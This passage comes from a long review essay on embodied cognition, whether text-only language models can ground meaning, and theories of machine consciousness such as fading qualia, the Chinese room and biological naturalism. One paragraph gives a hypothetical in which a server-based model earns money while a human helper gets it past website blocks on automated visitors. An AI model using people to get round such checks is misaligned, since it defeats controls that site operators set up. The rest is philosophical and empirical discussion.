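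Blind people know a good deal about colour. When researchers asked people blind from birth how similar various colours were, some gave answers matching the colour wheel, with orange between red and yellow. Blind people also know that lemons tend to share a colour while cars can be any colour. They are fairly good at the colours of fruit and vegetables, but in one study they did not seem to know the typical colours of animals. Ostarek and Bottini suggest a practical reason. A banana's colour is worth knowing because a black one may be rotten, but an elephant's colour seldom matters to anyone. Sighted people's talk about animals is also a surprisingly unreliable guide to the animals' colours.

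When sighted people compared colours during brain scans, activity in a visual area reflected how similar the colours were. In blind people, activity in areas associated with language reflected this instead. This suggests that blind people are not privately doing what Locke's man did, representing each colour by a sound or texture.

Ostarek and Bottini conclude from this that re-creating sensory experience is not strictly necessary for using a concept, but they leave open that it helps people who can do it. In one experiment they describe, 205 people decided whether words referred to living things while doing a visual task with meaningless shapes. The visual task interfered more with words for things that people know largely by sight. Sighted people therefore seem to use their visual system when they think about such things, while blind people manage with something else. We can't infer from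 how most people grasp a concept that nobody could grasp it another way.

These cases are good evidence that people can think about what a particular limb or sense does without having it. They aren't evidence against Jaeger's view that intelligence requires a living thing with something at stake, because everyone in the studies had a heartbeat, got hungry, and learned to speak from people who looked after them.

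### Two famous effects, tested again

Supporters of embodied cognition have also relied on experiments with ordinary volunteers, some of which have fared badly when other laboratories repeated them.

In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people whether sentences made sense. Some sentences described movement towards the reader ("Art handed you the pen") and others described movement away ("You handed Art the pen"). To answer, people had to move a hand towards or away from their body. They responded faster when the hand moved in the direction the sentence described. In the first experiment, with 35 people, the difference was 155 milliseconds, almost 9 per cent of the average response time. Glenberg and Kaschak took this to show that understanding the sentence involved preparing the movement it described.

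*A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) repeated a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. The team, which included both Glenberg and Kaschak, published its methods and its standards for success in advance, and analysed the responses of 1,278 people. The average times below come from the 12 laboratories that tested native English speakers, and run from the start of the sentence to the moment the person began to move.

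| Direction of the sentence | Response towards the body | Response away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the listener | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| Away from the listener | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

The matching response was 1 millisecond faster with the first kind of sentence and 1 millisecond slower with the second, so the overall effect was zero. No laboratory found a reliable effect. The team had decided beforehand that anything under 50 milliseconds would be too small to matter, and it estimated that any real effect was within about 10 milliseconds of zero.

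Some researchers doubt that this settles the matter. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper by researchers in the field, observes that the individual results in almost every laboratory formed two clusters, one on each side of zero. It also notes that the procedure was complicated, because people had to decide on every trial whether to respond at all, and the direction of the response kept changing. Both points are reasonable, and a simpler procedure might find an effect. But the theory predicted that matching would make people faster, so a cluster of people whom it made slower does not support the theory.

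Morey and colleagues were careful not to claim too much. Their result doesn't contradict the brain recordings in which the word "kick" activates areas that control kicking. Even a positive result would have proved less than people once hoped, because a sentence about giving and a movement away from the body could both activate the same abstract idea of "away" without any imagined movement. Ostarek and Bottini think many similar experiments have this weakness.

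Parkinson's disease allows a more direct test because it damages the system for movement. If understanding verbs depends on that system, people with the disease should have particular trouble with action verbs. Many studies reported that they do, but a lot of these compared verbs with nouns, which differ in other ways. A later study with closely matched words found no particular trouble with action verbs.

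The other famous effect concerns smiling. If emotion starts in the body, as William James thought, a smile might make a person happier. In the original experiment, Fritz Strack and colleagues asked people to look at cartoons while holding a pen either between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, or between their lips, which prevents one. The teeth group found the cartoons funnier. *Kinds of Replication* reports that when 17 research teams repeated the experiment with 1,894 people, the average difference in ratings was only 0.03.

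Researchers who believed in the effect, doubted it or were undecided, Strack among them, then designed a larger experiment together. *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022) reports data from 3,878 people in 19 countries. People who suspect that smiling should cheer them up may say they feel happier to oblige the researchers, so the main analysis excluded anyone who showed any sign of guessing the purpose. It also excluded people who were inattentive or didn't follow the instructions, which left 1,504. Each person rated their happiness after a smiling pose and after a neutral one, on a scale that spanned six points.

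| How people posed | Average gain in happiness from smiling |
|---|---|
| Copying a photograph of a smile | 0.49 |
| Moving particular facial muscles as instructed | 0.40 |
| Holding a pen in the teeth instead of the lips | 0.04 |

The effect averaged 0.31 across all three tasks, about the same as the effect of looking at pleasant pictures. The first two tasks also made people happier than an unrelated filler task did, so the tedium of keeping a straight face doesn't fully explain the effect. The pen task may have failed because holding the pen doesn't produce a proper smile. The pen may still have some effect, since *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces* reports that people rated happy faces more positively with a pen in their teeth, though it made no difference to their ratings of neutral or angry faces.

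So James seems to have been partly right about happiness. But anyone who copies a photograph of a smile knows they are smiling, and may take this as a clue to how they feel. The experiment can't exclude that, because people can notice their own smile without guessing the experiment's purpose. And a small change in mood is evidence that the body influences feelings, not that thinking depends on the body.

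### What can a program learn about hands from text?

A language model provides a more drastic test than any person could. If people understand words through their senses and movements, a model trained only on text should do worst with the parts of meaning that come from handling, tasting and seeing things, and better with the parts that people can learn from conversation.

Psychologists have asked large numbers of people to rate how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each sense and through actions of body parts such as the hand or mouth. Researchers can give a language model the same instructions and compare its ratings with the human averages, as Xu and colleagues did in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites their study as evidence that models may struggle to judge the sensory and motor aspects of words presented on their own, which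 is roughly what the embodied view would predict. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see such work more broadly as a way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through their senses, since people ordinarily learn from both at once.

Newer models have replaced those that Xu and colleagues tested, so the exact size of the gap matters less than its cause. One later result suggests that the gap isn't permanent. Wu, Conde and colleagues trained models further on part of a set of human ratings, and *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that this improved the models' ratings substantially, even though they still had no body. Perhaps the information was already implicit in the text and the extra training brought it out, or perhaps the models learned the raters' habits.

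The evidence from blind people suggests that the original gap exists because writers seldom mention what their readers can see for themselves. Text is therefore a poor record of some facts, including the colours of animals. A model that has trouble with such facts may lack information that a photograph or a table of figures might supply as well as a body would.

A good score on the ratings wouldn't show that a model understands what gripping is. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* describes the disagreement as open and makes a sensible proposal, which is to look for measurable differences between models that have only text and models whose concepts are also connected to the world. If there are none, there is little reason to think the connection matters for the task. If researchers do find differences, new data from people should show which kind of model is more like a human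 mind.

### What systems without bodies can do

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, note that programs without bodies play chess and Go better than any person, predict the structures of proteins accurately, and have found faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). These tasks have definite goals and clear measures of success, so they fall within what Jaeger would call small worlds.

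Language models are a better test of generality because the same program can translate a letter, correct computer code and answer a question about tax. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that some had passed the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. This is strong evidence of conversational ability, but Ned Block's imaginary machine with its stored list of replies would also pass.

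Understanding stories about people is a more revealing case, because Haugeland thought a machine that cared about nothing could not do it. Psychologists test this ability in children with stories in which a character has a false belief, such as thinking a toy is still in its old place after someone has moved it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) reviews how language models do on these and harder tests. In one study, GPT-4 models did at least as well as people on most of the tests and fell short only at spotting social blunders. Researchers later attributed that failure to excessive caution about committing to an answer, not to an inability to work out what the characters knew. In another study, GPT-4 did better than adults at following thoughts about other people's thoughts, as in "she thinks that he hopes that they believe", when these were nested six levels deep.

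A third study found that performance dropped considerably when the experimenters reworded the problems to make them tricky or unfamiliar. Bakshi considers the evidence inconclusive. GPT-4, released in 2023, is now an old model, so its failures are a poor guide to what systems without bodies can ever do. But its successes are less impressive if they depended on the problems resembling ones in its training text.

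*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on an August 2025 workshop, describes the same unevenness more generally. It credits language models with human or superhuman performance on a range of language tasks, but describes them as fragile, because small changes to a problem that wouldn't trouble a person can cause them to make mistakes. A model's internal numbers also stop changing once training ends, whereas people keep learning all their lives. Neither weakness obviously comes from the lack of a body. A program could in principle keep learning from new text, though the attempts that Fellous and colleagues mention damaged what the model had already learned.

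These results add to the case against Jaeger's claim that only living things can tell what is relevant. Language models can make sense of ordinary requests and stories on a very wide range of subjects, though not always reliably. Dreyfus and Haugeland could still say that the models don't understand what they are doing. They may be right, but that is a different objection, and it no longer helps us much in predicting what the models will fail to do.

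The results are much weaker evidence against the idea that bodies were necessary at some stage. People who had burned themselves wrote about it, so a language model can explain that a hot stove hurts. *Language writ large* suggests that some of the apparent depth in a model's answers comes from constraints inherent in human language on a large scale. If so, those constraints came from people with bodies. Models show that a system can do without bodily experience of its own when it has an enormous record of people's.

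AlphaGo Zero is a partial exception, since it learned Go without studying any human games, but people gave it the rules and the criterion for winning. Nobody has trained a system to anything like general competence without data from living creatures, so it is still possible that such competence depends on some creature having had a body first.

### Is it a body that matters, or contact with the world?

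*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, *NeuroAI and Beyond* and *What General Intelligence Requires* give three quite different accounts of what general intelligence needs. They also use the term in different senses.

| | Ma and Narayanan | Fellous and colleagues | Bakshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What intelligence is | Motivation, prediction, understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience | Behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment | The ability to acquire and use skills in any area, given enough time and information |
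| What it requires | Grounding, but not a body | A body, and possibly more | 23 separate things, including grounding |
| Main argument | A program in a digital environment could have all four abilities | Every agreed example of intelligence has a body | Progress on one requirement doesn't bring progress on the others |

Grounding is the connection between a system's symbols and what they are about, and a body is one of several things that can provide it. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* argues that even people's concepts are grounded in their situation and in regular features of the world, such as the constant downward pull of gravity, as well as in their bodies. A program that writes code, runs it and gets an error message has a modest form of grounding, because the computer's response doesn't depend on what the program predicted.

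Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that intelligence needs a body. They argue that all uncontroversial examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that human intelligence developed gradually from the kinds of behaviour seen in other animals. This is weak evidence that a body is necessary. Octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees also consist of cells and need oxygen, but it doesn't follow that an intelligent machine must. Fellous and colleagues suggest that a body may be what turns "simulated" general intelligence, which they think language models may already have, into real general intelligence. The features they think an intelligent agent with a body would need include quick adaptation, learning and memory. If a system without a body acquired all of these features, it would be hard to see what about its intelligence was still only simulated.

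They also use "embodied" broadly, to include a simulated creature in a simulated world, as long as the creature has a form with physical constraints and can act on its surroundings. Ma and Narayanan reserve the word for presence in the physical world. The two sides could therefore agree about a virtual animal that learned to hunt in a virtual forest, and disagree only about whether to call it embodied. They still disagree about a program that works entirely through files and websites.

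Bakshi argues that no single improvement, whether a body or a bigger model, will produce general intelligence. Grounding is one of Bakshi's 23 requirements, and the paper gives four arguments for it. The first two are that a model's symbols may connect only to other symbols, and that human concepts develop through handling things. The third comes from law, where an agent whose words had no connection to the shared world could not be a witness. The fourth comes from economics. Such an agent's statements would be useless to a market, where people rely on statements to coordinate. The last two arguments are reasons to want grounding in a system that people must trust, which isn't quite the same as showing that intelligence is impossible without it.

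Bakshi also holds that better scores on existing tests don't show that a system meets the requirements. This is true of narrow tests, but it can't be true of performance in general, because Bakshi defines general intelligence by what a system can learn to do. If a program could acquire skills in any area while lacking one of the 23 features, that feature would not be a requirement. To Bakshi's credit, the paper makes five predictions and gives, for each, a kind of test and a result that would refute it.

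Ma and Narayanan try to show directly that a body is unnecessary by taking their four abilities in turn. Motivation requires a way to rank situations, and the ranking has to come from outside the symbols. Prediction doesn't need grounding, since language models predict without it. Understanding cause and effect requires acting and observing the results. Learning from experience requires a ranking and a way to reach better situations. A digital environment could provide all of this if it behaved consistently. They regard staying alive as just one very difficult goal and see no reason why another sufficiently difficult goal shouldn't also lead to intelligence.

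Their example is a language model on a server that has to earn a set amount of money in a fixed time. It can write files, make software tools and use the internet. It might sell corrections to other people's code, compare what each kind of work brings in, and do more of whatever pays best. A person helps by transferring money and getting past website blocks on automated visitors, but only follows the model's instructions.

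This person may be lending the program a body, but if the ideas all come from the program, the helper isn't the source of its intelligence. Bauby's assistant gave him much the same help, and nobody thinks she was the author of his book. The need for a helper is a stronger objection to the claim that the program could replace a person altogether, since someone still has to do the physical part.

Ma and Narayanan concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build. They also accept that a feel for how physical things behave might require a body, but deny that intelligence requires such a feel. That is hard to defend if general intelligence means the ability to do the range of cognitive tasks that people can. Someone planning how to get a piano down a narrow staircase has to judge how it will tip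 and where it will stick before anyone lifts it. Text, video and simulation may be enough to learn this, but finding out would take experiments with machines, not a definition of intelligence.

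## Is consciousness a kind of computation?

An experiment could show whether a machine can judge how a piano will tip on a staircase. It would be much harder to find out whether the machine felt pain if the piano crushed its hand, because no performance test directly measures felt experience.

Computational functionalism is the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness. It builds on a broader view, functionalism, which identifies a mental state by what it does. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing, distress and a wish for it to stop. The computational version adds that this pattern of causes and effects is a computation, so anything that carries it out feels pain, whether it is made of cells or silicon. One can accept functionalism without this addition, because not everything identified by what it does is a computation. A heart, for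 example, is identified by its pumping of blood, which no computation can do.

The main rival is biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems and not on computation alone.

### One neuron at a time

The best-known argument for computational functionalism is a thought experiment about replacing a brain bit by bit. Chalmers (1995) used it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* to defend the principle that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious being has exactly the same kind of experience, including the same "qualia", or felt qualities, such as the redness of red. A functional organisation is the causal pattern among a system's parts, much like the one in his test for whether an object runs a program. It must be described in enough detail to determine everything the system would do, and Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron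 description is probably enough.

The argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose the principle is false. Then there could be a silicon copy of a conscious person, with a chip for every neuron and the same organisation, that feels nothing.
2. Replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to its neighbours exactly as the neuron did. Tiny converters turn the incoming chemical signals into digital ones and turn the chip's output back into chemistry.
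3. Replace a neighbouring neuron, connect the two chips directly, and carry on until no neurons remain. The organisation stays the same throughout, so the person's behaviour does too.
4. Experience was rich at the start and absent at the end. Either it went out all at once or it faded.
5. If it went out all at once, one neuron made the difference, and a surgeon could turn a whole field of experience on and off by swapping a single cell. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that in it.
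6. If it faded, someone partway along has faint experiences but behaves normally. Chalmers calls him Joe and puts him at a basketball game. Joe sees a tepid pink while he exclaims at the bright red uniforms, and he complains of a throbbing headache when he feels barely a twinge.
7. Joe is conscious and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the supposition in step 1.

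The argument depends almost entirely on the premise behind step 7, that a rational conscious being can't be massively mistaken about its own experience. Chalmers knows that some blind people insist they can see, but points out that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. Searle imagined that the patient might notice what was happening and try to cry out that he was going blind, while his voice calmly reported a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when he was enjoying the game.

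Critics reject the premise. Ned Block objects that the argument assumes what it should prove, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth reports in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). If experience depends on the brain's material, it would change as the material changed, and the person might not notice. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes a similar point about a second version of the argument, in which a switch passes control back and forth between a neural circuit and a silicon one, and an apple looks red, then blue, then red again. Chalmers thinks it absurd that he could pay full attention to the apple and notice nothing. Schwitzgebel does not find this absurd if the front of the brain gets exactly the same signals from the back whichever circuit is in control.

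The critics have a point. Our evidence that sane people know roughly what they feel comes from people whose brains are all neurons, and whether it extends to Joe is close to the question at issue. Asking him wouldn't help, because the set-up guarantees that he will praise the red uniforms whatever he sees. But if we reject the premise and allow that experience can change without any effect on thought, our own experiences may be changing now without our noticing, since the molecules in our neurons change all the time. A critic could reply that replacing living tissue with more living tissue is a much smaller change than replacing it with silicon, though Chalmers sees no principled reason to draw the line there.

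Other critics doubt step 2. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a chemical signal that passes freely through cell membranes. To respond as a neuron does, a chip would have to detect it in too many places to be practical. A 2023 study that Seth cites suggests that neurons fire some spikes to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, so even spiking may partly serve to maintain the cell.

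Chalmers answered this sort of objection in advance. If silicon can't do a neuron's job, then no silicon system has the brain's organisation, and the principle doesn't apply to silicon. This protects the principle but makes it weaker support for the view that computers could be conscious. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle is consistent with laws of nature on which only neurons and similar cells could have the required organisation. The principle also covers only systems organised like a being that is already conscious. A language model isn't a copy of anyone's brain, so the argument gives no direct reason to think it conscious or unconscious.

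### A room and a nation

Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the most famous argument against the view that consciousness is a kind of computation. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which make excellent answers. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he hasn't understood a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He thought a machine could have a mind, since he counted brains as machines, but only if it had causal powers equal to a brain's.

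The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, so his ignorance proves little. Chalmers gives this reply some support by describing how a brain could be turned into such a room in stages. He imagines tiny people replacing the neurons, one for each. Each person then takes over more neurons, keeping a written record of their states, until one person does all the work with a huge pile of notes. If experience survives the switch to chips, it should survive this too, though it wouldn't belong to the last worker, who only updates the notes. But the reply works only for a room whose notes follow the organisation of a brain, not for one whose rule book just lists good answers, as Block's filing system does.

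One reply to Searle is that a robot body with a camera and limbs would give the room's symbols some connection with the world. Searle answered that the camera only brings the man more symbols and the motors only use the ones he sends out. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, agree and adopt Alexander Lerchner's recent version of the point. A robot's sensor turns heat into a voltage and a converter turns the voltage into numbers, so the program only deals with numbers. This argument seems to rule out feeling in brains too, because a brain never receives heat either, only spikes from nerves in the skin. Bishop and Nasuto therefore need a further reason why spikes can give rise to feeling and numbers can't, and they look for it in metabolism.

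Block's own example replaces the neurons with the people of China. Each person follows a neuron's rules, so that together they have the functional organisation of a brain. Block thought it bizarre to suppose that the nation would then have a mind and feel, say, a toothache that no citizen felt.

Chalmers agrees that this is hard to believe, but he finds it just as hard to believe that 100 billion cells can feel a toothache, which they do. That seems a good reason to distrust our intuitions about strange systems, but it doesn't support the claim that the nation is conscious. To support that claim, Chalmers needs the replacement argument, which has a doubtful premise.

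### What is a storm made of?

Searle warned against expecting a simulated brain to have feelings, since a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. The usual reply is that a program that simulates adding really does add. A reader in the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* adds that a program that simulates an old Atari console really does let you play the games.

A storm is made of moving air and water, and calculating where the water will go doesn't put any water in the computer. Adding, however, is a relation between numbers, so a simulated calculator that shows 12 when someone enters 7 and 5 has added them. That person can use the result to pay a bill, just as they could with a real calculator.

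| | What makes something a case of it | Does simulating it produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rainstorm | Wind and falling water | No |
| Digestion | Chemical breakdown of food | No |
| Addition | The right answer for the numbers given | Yes |
| Playing an Atari game | The right response to each move | Yes |
| Toothache | Disputed | Disputed |

So, as Seth puts it, a simulation of something is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if computation is sufficient for it. Someone might object that the simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth replies that this assumes the simulated person can feel, which is the point in question. He is right, but Searle's remark has the same weakness, because it persuades only people who already think that an experience such as a toothache is more like rain than like a calculation.

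Even if consciousness is a kind of computation, a simulation that reproduced everything a person said and did might not be conscious. Two programs can give the same answer by different steps, as when one multiplies 6 by 4 and another adds four sixes. If consciousness depends on the steps, the simulation might be performing the wrong computation.

### Seth's case for living machines

Seth's article contains one of the fullest recent arguments for biological naturalism. He starts by separating intelligence, which is about what a system can do, from consciousness, which is about what it is like to be that system. On this definition, a good enough simulation of intelligent behaviour may actually be intelligent. Seth thinks people conflate the two because they know they are conscious, pride themselves on their intelligence, and treat language as a sign of both. Saying that a language model "hallucinates"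 when it makes things up also suggests that it has perceptions. He prefers "confabulates", which describes something the model does.

*From chemistry to cognition* distinguishes cognition from consciousness slightly differently. It describes cognition as working out what is going on in the world, and consciousness as managing conflicts among the demands of a system whose own survival is at stake. On either account, a machine could become more and more capable without coming any closer to having experiences.

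Seth then argues that brains lack the division between software and hardware that engineers build into computers. Geoffrey Hinton calls computation that can move from one machine to another "immortal", because it outlives any particular machine. Immortal computation takes a lot of energy, because the machine has to keep correcting small errors so that every 1 stays a 1. Seth infers that brains, which use very little energy, can't work this way. If they compute at all, he argues, their computations are "mortal" and can't be separated from the tissue that performs them.

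Experiments by Adrian Thompson in the 1990s show how this can happen even in electronics. Thompson took chips with circuits that could be rearranged and used a process modelled on natural selection to find arrangements that did a given job. Some of the resulting circuits depended on how far certain components were from the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, so Thompson tried to remove this dependence by evolving his circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. This fits Chirimuuta's argument that natural selection would make use of whatever physical properties of a cell it could.

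Seth has a good argument that brains don't work like laptops, but it's less clear that the argument rules out a laptop performing the same computation less efficiently. He accepts that a digital computer might simulate a mortal computation, but says the simulation would be a different computation and might not be exact. Whether that matters depends on whether consciousness is more like the storm or the calculator.

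The positive half of Seth's case starts from predictive processing, a theory of perception in which the brain constantly predicts the signals it is about to receive from the senses. It compares each prediction with the signal that arrives and uses the error to revise its guess about what caused the signal. What we consciously see is the brain's current best guess. The brain can also reduce the error by acting so that the prediction comes true, and he thinks this matters most for signals from inside the body. For example, a prediction that the blood will be at 37 degrees works as a target, and shivering helps to meet it.

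Seth uses this difference to explain why experiences feel the way they do. We use sight mainly to find out what is there, and we see objects laid out in space. Interoception serves mainly to keep the body within safe limits, and in emotions we experience things as going well or badly. He thinks the experience of being a self depends on these perceptions of the body, so that we are conscious of ourselves first of all as something that has to be kept alive.

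He extends the idea down to single cells by means of the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things persist. It uses a measure of how unexpected a state is:

surprise = −ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability of the state according to the organism's own model. Suppose a person's model gives a body temperature near 37 degrees a probability of 0.99 and a temperature near 41 degrees a probability of 0.001. The first has a surprise of about 0.01 and the second about 6.9. An organism that keeps its surprise low stays in the narrow range of states in which it can live. It can't measure surprise directly, but "free energy" is never smaller than surprise and depends only on the organism's signals and predictions. Under some standard assumptions, reducing it amounts to reducing prediction error. Seth takes this as a sign that metabolism, which keeps a cell going, and perception,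 which produces experience, may be in some sense the same physical process.

He concludes that probably only living things are conscious, though not all of them, and that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, but not necessarily carbon-based. He says that his case isn't conclusive and that he may be entirely wrong.

Predictions and errors sound much like computation, and engineers do write programs that work this way. Seth replies that in an organism the process is continuous and inseparable from its material, and that the programs are only weak imitations of it. But he reserves the word "computation" for what a Turing machine does. On a broader definition that includes analogue computers, part of his disagreement with computational functionalists would be about what the word means.

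The larger gap is between two claims that Seth himself distinguishes. The first is that we can understand human consciousness only by remembering that we are living creatures, and the second is that consciousness requires life. His account of emotion fits the finding that racing hearts made mice cautious, and it is good evidence for the first claim but weaker evidence for the second. Human experience may be so much about the body because it evolved in animals that had to look after their bodies, and a mind with a different history might be conscious of other things.

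### Spiders, corals and the definition of life

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biology but thinks the predictive framework is mistaken. In its ambitious form, the framework treats avoiding surprise as the purpose of everything an organism does. Godfrey-Smith's counterexample is the male funnel-web spider, which can spend years in its den ambushing whatever walks past. Staying there would be the least surprising thing it could do, but no female will ever come to the den, so the male has to leave and face the risks outside in order to mate.

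Seth earlier answered objections like this by saying that organisms must let some things change to keep others the same. That doesn't explain why the spider leaves home, since its body would be perfectly stable if it stayed. Corals are an even stronger counterexample. They release eggs and sperm into the sea in response to cues from their surroundings, but they never find out whether the timing was good. Good timing therefore can't make their later sensations more predictable.

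These examples weaken the claim that all living things exist to reduce surprise. They don't affect the narrower theory of perception, and Godfrey-Smith doesn't intend them to. But Seth needs the broader claim to link experience with metabolism, and without it he loses his most direct argument for connecting consciousness to life.

Kleiner raises a different problem in *Defining Biological Naturalism*: engineers may soon build machines with most of the properties on Seth's list. There are already AI systems based on predictive processing, chips that work in continuous time, and robots with bodies. A biological naturalist who says that consciousness depends on any of these will have to accept that a suitable machine is conscious, or keep switching to whatever feature of life nobody has yet copied.

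Kleiner suggests avoiding this dilemma by redefining biological naturalism as the view that no single formal description picks out what conscious organisms have in common. If this view is true, engineers could never make something conscious by design, because they need a formal description of what they build. The new definition avoids the problem of a shrinking list, but the view would be very hard to confirm because nobody could check every possible description. Seth might do better to accept the first half of the dilemma, since he has already said that a machine that was alive in the right way could be conscious.

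The biologist Michael Levin has made "xenobots", small clusters of frog cells that organise themselves and behave in ways that neither frogs nor their cells normally do. Seth cites them as evidence of how much living material can do. Levin's commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what could be conscious. Its reasons are that very simple systems have unexpected abilities and that people can now combine evolved and engineered materials. Such combinations do make it harder to draw a sharp line between life and machinery. The unexpected abilities are less relevant, since Seth's first point was that ability and consciousness can occur separately.

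### Does the machine matter more than the program?

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru think both sides define computation too narrowly. They set out their alternative, biological computationalism, in *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (Research in Estonia, 2026). They accept that brains compute, but say this computation has three properties that ordinary computers lack.

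Computation in the brain is a hybrid of separate events and continuous change. A spike either happens or it doesn't, but it depends on voltages and chemical concentrations that vary smoothly, and it changes them in turn. The brain's scales are also inseparable. A programmer can ignore a laptop's transistors, but Milinkovic and Aru argue that in a brain, what happens in a single channel in a cell membrane and what happens across the whole brain affect each other, so one couldn't write down the program at any one level and leave out the rest. The brain's computation is also tied to metabolism. A brain has little energy available, which limits the signals it can send and what it can learn. They suspect that the scales became interdependent because that saves energy.

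In their view, a brain's algorithm is its physical activity. They don't claim that only living things can be conscious. But if consciousness depends on this kind of computation, engineers who wanted to build a conscious machine would need a new kind of hardware that worked in the same way, and better programs for existing chips might not help. *Biological computation* similarly proposes that the computations of living things have "medium flexibility" rather than full medium independence, because computing and physical action are often intertwined in the same place at the same time.

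Milinkovic and Aru offer reasons to think that brains compute in an unusual way, but not that this makes them conscious. Austin Burgess noted in *The Debrief* that their paper is purely theoretical. Brains also do a lot of unconscious work with the same entangled, energy-saving tissue, so the three properties can't fully explain consciousness.

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, also holds that consciousness depends on the physical machine rather than the program it runs, but its reasons are not biological. It identifies an experience with a maximally unified pattern of causes and effects inside a physical system. "Integrated" means roughly that the whole system constrains its own future in a way that its parts, taken separately, do not.

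The theory's actual measure is far more elaborate, but a toy example with two lamps, each either on or off, shows the idea. In one device, each lamp copies its own state every second, so anyone watching a single lamp can predict it perfectly and learns nothing more about it by watching both. In another device, each lamp copies the other's state. If the first is on and the second is off, they swap, so nobody could predict either lamp without knowing the state of the other. Cutting the wires between the lamps would remove this dependence, but would change nothing in the first device.

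A network in which signals only move forwards has no integration and, on this theory, no consciousness. The right loops give a network some consciousness, whatever it is made of, but they must exist physically and not just be described in a program. If an ordinary computer ran a perfect simulation of a brain, whether it was conscious would depend on how its own circuits affect one another, and their structure is nothing like a brain's. Seth concludes that the theory counts against consciousness in conventional AI but doesn't make life a requirement for consciousness.

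### What could biology show?

The disagreement is clearest over whether a perfect simulation of a human brain, run on an ordinary digital computer, would be conscious.

| View | What consciousness depends on | The simulated brain |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | The right computation | Conscious |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Being alive in the right way | Very probably not conscious |
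| Biological computationalism | Computation that is inseparable from its material | Probably not conscious |
| Integrated information theory | Physical causal structure | Not conscious as the brain was |

The simulated brain would say it was conscious because the original did, so its claim would not settle whether it was. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) start from this difficulty in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*. They divide biological naturalism into two types, one which holds that living tissue can process information in ways that nothing else can, and one which does not.

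If it can't, then a chip could in principle take over the work of a crucial brain region without any effect on what the patient says or does. A biological naturalist might still believe that the patient's experience has gone, but no experiment could support this, because every experiment on consciousness relies on what people report or how they behave. Klatzmann and Doerig point out that the case is no longer purely hypothetical, since researchers have put electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind person, who reported simple visual experiences. Someone who thinks that only biology counts would have to accept that there might be no experience behind these reports, and could never find out.

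They claim only that no evidence could support this type of biological naturalism, not that it is false. The same problem affects its opponents more than they admit. Computational functionalism predicts that the patient with the chip will go on reporting vivid colours, but anyone who knew that the chip did the same job would predict that too. Chalmers himself says there is no point in performing his experiment with the switch, because we already know what the subject will report.

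The other type of biological naturalism is testable. If consciousness depends on something that living tissue can do and chips can't, then changing that feature should change what people experience. Klatzmann and Doerig ask for evidence both that consciousness depends on the feature and that machines can't have it, and find that existing proposals tend to support only one of these claims. For instance, experimental evidence links consciousness to the way dendrites combine signals, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't combine them in the same way. Other features may be extremely hard to build into a machine, but nobody has shown that consciousness depends on them.

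Brains are also continuous, while digital computers round off values. In a chaotic system, a tiny rounding error grows until the simulation diverges from the real system. Klatzmann and Doerig give much the same answer as Simon, that a computer can reproduce how hurricanes behave in general even if it can't predict a particular one. Someone who thinks consciousness is different needs to say which feature of it is lost in the rounding. This is a fair demand whether or not a simulation has the physical properties of what it simulates.

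Some of the experiments they call for look possible. Nick Lane, a biochemist, has proposed that anaesthetics work by disrupting processes in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food. If researchers could show that this disruption comes first and causes the loss of consciousness, the case for metabolism would be much stronger, particularly if drugs that didn't affect mitochondria didn't have the same effect. Seth mentions mathematical measures of whether events at one scale are self-contained. Researchers could apply them to brain recordings to test whether knowing the chemistry as well as all the spikes improves predictions of the next spikes. If it doesn't, that would count against the claim that a brain's scales can't be separated.

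Even a clear result would need interpreting. Lane's mitochondria might matter only because neurons need energy to compute, just as a power cut stops a calculator without showing that addition is a form of electricity. If researchers found something that only living tissue can do, a computational functionalist could agree that only living things are conscious, because only they can perform the right computation. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that both views could be true in this way.

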